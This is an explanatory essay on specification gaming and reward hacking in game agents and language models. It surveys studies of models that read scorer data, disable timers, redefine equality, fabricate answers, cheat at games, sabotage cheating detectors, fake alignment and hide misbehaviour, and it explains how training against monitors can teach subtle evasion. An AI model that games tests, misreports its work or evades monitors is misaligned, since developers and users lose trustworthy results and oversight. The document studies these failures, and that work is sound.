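If the model writes three correct programs and one with the special case, and only a full pass earns a point, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is −0.58 for each correct program and 1.73 for the one with the special case. Training therefore makes the model less likely to write correct programs and more likely to write the special case. If all four programs had been correct, each would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing. Training can strengthen an exploit only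 after it appears in at least one attempt.

A model can also game tests that contain no mistakes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives several examples involving o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already worked out the correct answer to check the result against. o3's program searched the scoring program's data for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3's code redefined "equals" so that the comparison with the right answer always succeeded.

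### Eight settings for measuring gaming

METR found these exploits while testing what models could do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) introduces eight settings designed to measure gaming.

| Setting | What the model has to do | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Give each customer a link for rating the conversation | Withholding the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
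| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty file | Submitting an invented answer that passes a loose check, without reporting the gap |
| Email assistant | Tell the user which emails to read | Hiding a suggestion to replace the email assistant more often than a suggestion to replace a different assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
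| Coding (an easy and a hard setting) | Write a program for a problem with one incorrect test | Passing every test |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score highest | Choosing that answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more reward | Choosing the bad one |

In the customer service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference between two rates. If a model withholds the link from 30 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20 percent. A model that omits the link by mistake, equally often for both groups, scores zero.

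The coding settings work like the squaring example. A language model made the first test in each problem subtly wrong. The model under test gets three tries, and after each one it receives the expected and actual output for every test. The feedback from the first failure therefore includes the exact wrong output that would pass. The model can also enter a command to give up. A correct program can't pass every test, so a full pass is easy to interpret.

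All the leading models in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. But when Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file in the data-entry task, it read the marking program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

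In some of the settings, a model may exploit the grader because it has misunderstood the task. A model that learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer might take this as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed ambiguities like this, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of exploitation. That is a fair reply, though it doesn't show how much of a high rate is due to confusion.

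### What reasoning training changes

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether reasoning training makes gaming more common by comparing four pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a 170 percent rise would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The 32 percent rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. The next smallest rise, 56 percent, was from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

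Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301 percent in the three settings that involve coding, which include data entry, and by 43 percent in the other five. A rate of 10 percent would become about 40 percent in the coding settings and 14 percent in the others. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers train these models heavily on coding problems. The models may have practised similar exploits in training, or they may have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits, but the study can't separate the two.

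Some of the 301 percent rise also reflects greater ability rather than a change in what models are inclined to do. The earlier models had more trouble with complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't get as far as the marking program can't exploit it.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, extra effort made the Claude models game less and made o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. The Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, which suggests that some gaming is habitual and that a little reasoning can prevent it.

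The researchers then tried two simple remedies. One was to tell the model what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping it. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but gaming by the others stayed the same or rose slightly. The remedy worked best in data entry, where the rate fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. It worked less well for coding.

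The other remedy was to forbid the particular exploit, for example by telling the model not to write special cases for the tests. This lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared from the sales task but fell only modestly in the coding tasks. As with Osei's penalty for hiding dirt under a rug, someone has to know about the exploit before they can forbid it. The researchers expect such instructions to be less effective in real use, where nobody has a complete list of exploits.

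### Planted exploits in 21 games

Some of the earlier evidence came from chess. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research had language models play against a strong chess program. They reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* that some reasoning models tampered with the game's files instead of trying to outplay their opponent. The researchers used another language model to help judge what had happened in each game, and such judges make mistakes.

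Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the exploits themselves, so software could record every use and no judge was needed. They used 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the models simulated files to browse and edit while they played. Each of 12 models had five runs at each game, playing it three times in a row per run. A run counted as exploitative if the model used a planted exploit at any point.

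| Exploit | Games that offer it | Average share of runs | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file that contains the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Using a bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Writing text into what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall average, 8.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, 28.5 percent. A model's record on one exploit was a poor predictor of its record on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs less than any other model but was by far the most likely to interfere with its opponent's instructions.

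The high figure for bugs may include some mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, the planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a player who has lost track of the disks might do by accident. Google's Gemma 4 31B used bugs in 36 percent of runs and never used any of the other three exploits, which looks more like clumsiness than gaming. Reading a solution file is harder to do by accident, but the Wordle instructions didn't forbid it, and Roth and colleagues concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

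Further tests on five of the models varied one condition at a time. For most models and games, exploits became more common as the puzzles got harder, with fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. An exploit is more useful to a player who would probably lose without it. Forbidding exploits lowered the rate for all five models, but not to zero. Threatening the models had surprisingly little effect, and Claude and Gemini used exploits less often when told that their existence depended on winning.

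Models that used an exploit once nearly always did so again. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model often played several honestly before it found the solution file, and then kept using it. Roth and colleagues call this addictive and treat it as evidence that the behaviour is deliberate. The repetition does make an accident unlikely, but it need not involve anything like a craving, since the models remembered the earlier games and knew where the file was.

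### Trying to produce exploits by training

Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to see how a model came to behave like this. Researchers can instead train smaller models and watch how the behaviour develops. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using simple grid games that they converted into text.

One of the games, Boat Race, closely resembles CoastRunners. The agent should circle a small track, and it earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction. A score hidden from the agent measures its progress round the track. In one run, the untrained GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on to a single tile and back off. It carried on even after describing this back-and-forth movement in its written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without being told to. It averaged 24 points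 on the visible reward and 48 on the hidden score.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned to step back and forth. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. Proper laps had earned the other model a reward of 24, so the exploit scored no better than racing. The trained models settled on the exploit because it was only a step away, and they never produced a full lap for the algorithm to compare with it. In related games, Çağatan and Zhao tried rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore, giving it a longer memory and adding randomness, but none of these helped.

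In another game, the agent can take a short cut that is penalised only when a supervisor is present. After training, the largest model earned about 40 points on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score, which penalises the short cut whether or not a supervisor is there. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap between the two, but this model had started near the bottom on both. Training therefore improved its behaviour, though by less than one would infer from the visible reward alone.

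The prompts in these games didn't state the goal, so some of the failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. They stress that this was still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved with no stated goal. But stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, so the lack of a stated goal was probably a large part of the problem.

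Other researchers have struggled to get models to exploit tests at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose checking programs contain 26 kinds of flaw. The group trained models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on these problems and tried many variations of the method. Exploits increased very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told the models to look for them. Some apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests had missed.

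The difference from Boat Race probably arises because these exploits are harder to find. A boat can reach its exploit by moving one tile, whereas these models had to deduce most of theirs from hints in the problem description. If no attempt in the group contains the exploit, the algorithm cannot reinforce it.

EleutherAI then gave the models direct examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI hasn't established why the models differed in this way.

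### Whether models know what people wanted

The CoastRunners agent didn't know it was in a race. METR argues that such ignorance no longer explains this behaviour in language models, which can usually describe what a user intended. After o3 produced its plan to copy the answer from the scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

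These answers show that o3 could recognise the intention when asked, but not that this recognition played any part while it was writing the program. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged its exploits to be acceptable. Its private reasoning is better evidence. OpenAI ran METR's exploit detector on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases. In these, the model had reasoned explicitly about the exploit. Roth and colleagues likewise found models that restated the rules of a game and then dismissed the legitimate ways to win.

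Good behaviour can also come from a misunderstanding. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, a safe agent shouldn't avoid a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it walked straight on to the tile, but its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, though one would expect it to help if o3 knew what users wanted. o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of the 20 runs. These results are much worse than those from the eight settings and the 21 games, but they come from a single task that o3 was already very likely to exploit.

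METR suggests that a model may treat a test as a puzzle in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Players of online games often say much the same. But METR knows of only one person who used an exploit like the models' when attempting its tasks, even though people could earn more money for a higher score. A few people did start their clocks late.

Exploits were also rare in most of METR's tests. An early version of o3 used them in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on a second set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. The second set may also have been harder, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from being able to read the program.

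### When cheating makes a model hard to measure

A year later, exploits were common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, a model's time horizon. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted a model as cheating if it got a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task had ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

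| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

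METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so open, since a company that can see cheating can probably also see worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

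METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Rates in more recent models

Companies have replaced most of the models in these studies. The eight-setting study tested Claude models from 2025, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported Anthropic's latest release in November 2026. Companies publish some safety results for new models in documents called system cards. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives figures for tasks that no model could complete honestly.

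| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Not to exploit the task | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Not to exploit the task | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than the older model, Opus 4.6, in every row, and the instruction helped it more. Opus 4.6 gamed the computer tasks more often with the instruction than without it, though this may be chance. All these rates come from tasks designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often the models game ordinary work.

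Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that this model, released in September, got the best result so far on the company's automated behaviour audit. It also says that Anthropic has extended its alignment testing to impossible tasks, "though it still has limits". An audit of thousands of different scenarios is useful, but its overall result doesn't measure how often a model games its tasks. Newer models do not necessarily game less, since METR's highest rate came from a model released in 2026. Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of large models can make the old failures worse.

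### Punishing the exploit or repairing the test

The obvious way to train a model out of this is to have a second model look for exploits and to punish the first when it finds one. METR warns that this also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. In an invented example, an attempt that passes earns 1 point, but loses 1 point instead if the monitor catches it cheating. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of blatant exploits and 10 percent of subtle ones. Their average rewards are

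blatant: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8,

subtle: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

If an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, its average reward is 0.3. Training would then remove the blatant exploits and replace them with subtle ones. The company's records would show that cheating had nearly stopped. METR cites experiments, including some at OpenAI, in which strong training against a monitor taught models to evade it.

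METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the test. When the monitor catches an exploit, the researchers repair the scoring program, and the model gets no reward for evading the monitor. This is slower, and it depends on people recognising exploits, which METR found hard even in 2025. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers from its files, but the files contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking, but admitted that it wasn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

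### From exploits to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to exploit tests also makes a model behave badly elsewhere. If it does, a company takes a greater risk by tolerating a few special cases in the code that its models write.

Researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to use the exploits, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. It sabotaged code meant to detect cheating, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, improved the model's behaviour in conversation,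 but it still misbehaved in some ways when working as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was allowed. It still learned the exploits, but it showed much less of the other misconduct. The researchers' explanation is that what a model learns from an action depends on how it understands that action. A model rewarded for cheating that it believes is wrong may learn to be the sort of agent that does wrong, whereas a model rewarded for the same action when it is permitted learns only how to pass a test. Players make a similar distinction, and people who bluff at poker don't usually become liars at work.

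The experiment shows only that the misconduct can spread. The researchers had told the model about the exploits and picked tasks where it could use them, so it probably learned to cheat far more thoroughly than a model would in ordinary training. EleutherAI's difficulty with Qwen suggests that some models wouldn't learn to cheat so thoroughly without help. A model given permission to cheat as a remedy also continues to pass tests without solving the tasks, so somebody still has to repair the tests.

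## How far the comparison between games and AI holds

Language models exploit coding tests much as the boat exploited its three targets. People often cite such cases to argue that more capable AI will cause serious trouble outside games. The argument has four steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Step in the argument | What people have observed | What remains extrapolation |
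|---|---|---|
| A game's score is a proxy for what its designer wanted | Score and goal parted in CoastRunners, NetHack and many online games | That nearly all scores are like this |
| A stronger search finds more of the places where proxy and goal part | Larger networks did more harm with five of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty proxies | That this holds for most proxies and for much stronger systems |
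| Developers also train AI systems outside games on proxies | They use clicks, ratings and coding tests | Very little |
| Stronger optimisation there will therefore produce outcomes that nobody wanted, at greater cost | A chatbot flattered its users, and agents broke into a company during a test | That such outcomes will grow worse as systems improve |

The conclusion also needs an assumption that people rarely state, which is that nobody will correct the proxy in time.

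### Scores that match the goal

Go is a counterexample to the claim that a score is only a proxy. Winning was the goal, so more searching produced better Go. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

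Whether winning is a good goal for a game-playing program depends on how people use it. If a club used the program to teach beginners, winning would be a poor measure of how well it taught. Even in competitive sport, people want more than wins. *Game-Making*, an essay on rules and machine learning, lists legal moves that help a side win but that players avoid because everyone hates them, such as hitting the batter with a pitch or overreacting to an injury.

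Rewards that match the goal are probably less common outside games. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, designers who reward a tutoring program for completed exercises are relying on their belief that the exercises lead to learning. The argument applies much less to tasks that resemble Go, such as proving a stated theorem while another program checks every step, because the score then closely matches the goal.

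### What a collection of exploits can't show

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They looked for surprising behaviour that emerged while people were working on something else, and mostly left out tests set up to tempt a system. The anecdotes are more natural as a result, but they don't show how often exploits occur, because nobody knows how many uneventful training runs there were. Some of the 26 are successes, such as Move 37. Even if all of them were exploits, the rate would be one in ten if there had been 260 runs, but one in a thousand if there had been 26,000.

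Selection also leaves out exploits that nobody notices. A burning boat is easy to notice, but a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object can pass for a success. The true rate of exploits could therefore be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

The anecdotes are still good evidence that the mechanism exists, and controlled studies can measure how often it occurs, though mostly on tasks chosen to tempt the system. METR found exploits in 0.7 percent of an early o3 version's runs on one large set of tasks, a rate perhaps closer to that of ordinary use. At that rate, a million runs would contain 7,000 exploits, but most might be trivial, so the rate is a poor measure of harm.

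The evidence is mixed on whether stronger search makes things worse. Larger networks did no extra harm with the other four of Pan and colleagues' proxies, and where a proxy's errors are mild enough, selecting harder for it keeps improving the true result. Claude Mythos Preview exploited impossible tasks less often than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

That last comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because two generations of a language model differ in much more than their ability to search. Developers also change the tests, the instructions and the training meant to discourage exploits. Pan and colleagues' simulations are a better test of the claim because they changed the network and kept the proxy fixed. A more defensible version is that stronger optimisation finds more exploits unless developers improve the objective, or the measures that discourage exploits, at least as quickly.

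### The agent that ignored the coin

The argument so far assumes that training produces a system that pursues the score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that it may not, even when the score is correct. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

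In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, apparently because it had learned to move right.

An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would have touched an invisible one. Their agent did only somewhat better. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points might come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

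Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. One agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them. The reward was correctly tied to opening chests, but the agent had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

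This happens only if training is varied enough to teach real skill and some other goal is correlated with the intended one in training but not later. On the original CoinRun levels, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the coin.

CoinRun therefore supports the conclusion of the argument from games, but for a different reason. A stronger search on the same training levels would not have revealed any problem with running right, and might only have produced an agent that ran faster.

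Small changes to training can remedy this failure, but only if developers know that the coin's position needs to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. What needs to vary is easy to see in a game with one coin, but much harder to see when a system has learned from millions of documents.

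*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests another reply, that the agent was merely confused and shouldn't be described as having a goal. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner. They then scored the mouse as if its task had been to reach the corner, a reward they had never used in training. Where it did badly at finding cheese, it did well at reaching the corner, so it wasn't just confused.

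In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) give better evidence that such goals are orderly. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and most with two in succession. Then they offered each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs. For each agent, they gave every object a numerical score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

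P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent picks A about 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar choices. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second.

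Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line or a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. So there doesn't seem to be a simple rule for predicting which feature an agent will follow.

Language models can do something similar. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was accurate, but the model learned to favour that position.

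### Whether systems pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not naturally produce systems that want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which needn't be a thought about reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins when it is rewarded, so the reward strengthens its habits of dealing with them. If it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any plan to do so.

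Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, training also favours agents that go to red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly want it. CoinRun fits this account well.

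Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Its argument is less convincing for a system that plans by searching for actions with a high predicted reward, because that system does use reward in its calculations.

Turner is probably right that the boat doesn't want points, but the argument from games doesn't require it to. Training had strengthened the boat's habit of turning in circles, and that habit keeps it from finishing the race whatever it wants. Turner's objection counts against a further prediction, that trained systems will try to seize control of the reward itself.

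He draws this distinction himself in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He accepts that language models often game specifications, but says they hardly ever try to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude to change its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader raised the case of a model that was supposed to make a program faster but instead overwrote the timer to show zero, leaving the program no faster. Another replied that this still isn't tampering with the reward function, because the timer is an input to the reward, like a camera.

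Turner has also withdrawn one of his original reasons. In 2022, he thought a system was unlikely to become a reward-seeker because it wouldn't know about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that they already have.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models try to please their grader. A model that does so behaves identically to one that tries to serve its developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task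 while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The effect of beliefs about the grader is the difference

gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when it rewards honesty).

The gap was 16 percentage points (40 − 24) for a version saved early in o3's training and 78 points (87 − 9) for a late version. The late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main change was that it became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

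The late version also followed the grader more on trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues then tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one point of style, cheating had raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. In the same comparison, the shift for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose much less, from 2 to 15 points.

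These results don't refute Turner. By his definition, a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The promise experiment couldn't test for this because finishing the task also earned the grader's approval. In one transcript that comes closer to a test, a user asked for an odd number, a block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. But the researchers say they picked their transcripts, and their method can't show whether a model values approval for itself or as a means to something else. The evidence of growth also comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short tasks.

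Still, Turner's claim is less reassuring than it was in 2022. If a model is honest only when it predicts that the grader will reward honesty, its developers have a problem, whatever the model's ultimate goal is.

### Four kinds of optimiser

A person with a game controller and a language model can both exploit a score, but they differ in ways that affect the argument.

| | Human player | Game agent | Recommender system | Language model |
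|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it know the intent? | Usually | No | No | Often, at least when someone asks |
| Can it choose to respect the intent? | Yes | No | No, but its engineers can change what it counts | To some extent, though training can weaken this |
| Can it influence the scorer? | Mainly where a person keeps the score | Only through a bug or a human judge | Yes, because users' behaviour is the score | Yes, through human raters and sometimes the marking program |
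| Who bears the cost? | The player and other players | Mostly the researchers | Users, creators and perhaps the public | Users and sometimes outsiders |
| Who can patch the rule? | The studio or the organisers | The researchers | The company | The developer |

A game agent does not know what the game's designers intended, so it cannot choose to respect their intent. Its failures may therefore tell us little about a system that can. But language models sometimes exploit a test even when they can state what the user wanted.

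Developers can try to teach restraint directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small model a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded exploits, and it learned to exploit them despite its rules. Scores can weaken people's scruples too, as value capture shows.

The argument is stronger when the player can influence the scorer. A player can persuade a referee, but not a program that counts points. *Game-Making* describes a match between two handball champions. One wanted to win on skill and would call the ball as he saw it, while the other treated disputing the line calls as a legitimate tactic. The people who judge a recommender system or chatbot are also the people it is supposed to serve, so its score may rise because their judgement has got worse.

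Who an exploit harms affects how much it matters, but not how likely it is. A player who farms loot wastes his own evening and perhaps spoils other people's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers have already used reinforcement learning to control plasma in fusion reactors, where an unexpected exploit would be much more serious than in a boat race.

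The ability to fix a faulty rule matters most to the conclusion. A game is a closed world in which the studio wrote every rule, can watch every player and can change a number for everyone at once, as Bungie did with the loot cave. But companies can correct deployed AI systems too. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update within three days.

But users could see the flattery, whereas a slow change in what people read or believe is harder to notice. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo advice that someone has already followed. Deployed systems can run into conditions that nobody tested, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin was moved. And a company may be slow to fix a ranking that makes money.

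The time taken to fix an exploit can matter as much as how often it occurs. Suppose people use a system 10 million times a day and it does something harmful in one use out of 10,000. That makes 1,000 harmful cases a day, which add up to 3,000 if the company fixes the fault in three days and 100,000 if it takes a hundred.

### What game designers can teach

Game designers have been closing exploits for decades, so one proposal is to hire them to help design objectives for AI systems. The idea appeals partly because games teach skills in a careful order. In a game about portals, for example, a player learns to walk, then to carry things, then to place portals, and only then to carry things through portals. A player who started in the last room might never realise that the portals mattered. Similarly, an AI system trained in a bad order might learn a crude goal before it can understand the intended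 one, and keep it.

Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist gives some support to the idea that the order of lessons matters. However, most known exploits come from loopholes in the rules, and no order of lessons would have removed the three targets from the CoastRunners lagoon. A level designer's habit of moving things around is more directly useful, since moving the coin in a few levels helped the CoinRun agent a great deal.

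Besides repairs like those that Jaffe describes, *Game-Making* lists abandoning the game as a response to a loophole. That is harder for an AI company whose customers depend on the product. In *Game-Making*'s example of closing a loophole, a cross-country runner won by cutting five miles off the course, and organisers responded with a rule that runners must stay on the path. Most major events now enforce this rule with GPS.

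Other parts of game designers' experience don't transfer well to AI. Players who find a dull but effective strategy complain about it, so designers hear about the fault from the people exploiting it, but a trained policy has no boredom to report. Designers can also decide what their game is about, within the limits that players will accept, whereas an AI objective often affects people who never agreed to play. Finally, designers usually release a game, see what thousands of people do to it, and patch it, which works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

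A related suggestion is to have AI systems search games for exploits and report any that seem to break the spirit of the game. This would use a language model's knowledge of the intent behind the game, and the developer could reward the report instead of the high score. But a reward for reports would be another proxy, and a model could earn it by reporting harmless strategies as exploits unless somebody checked the reports.
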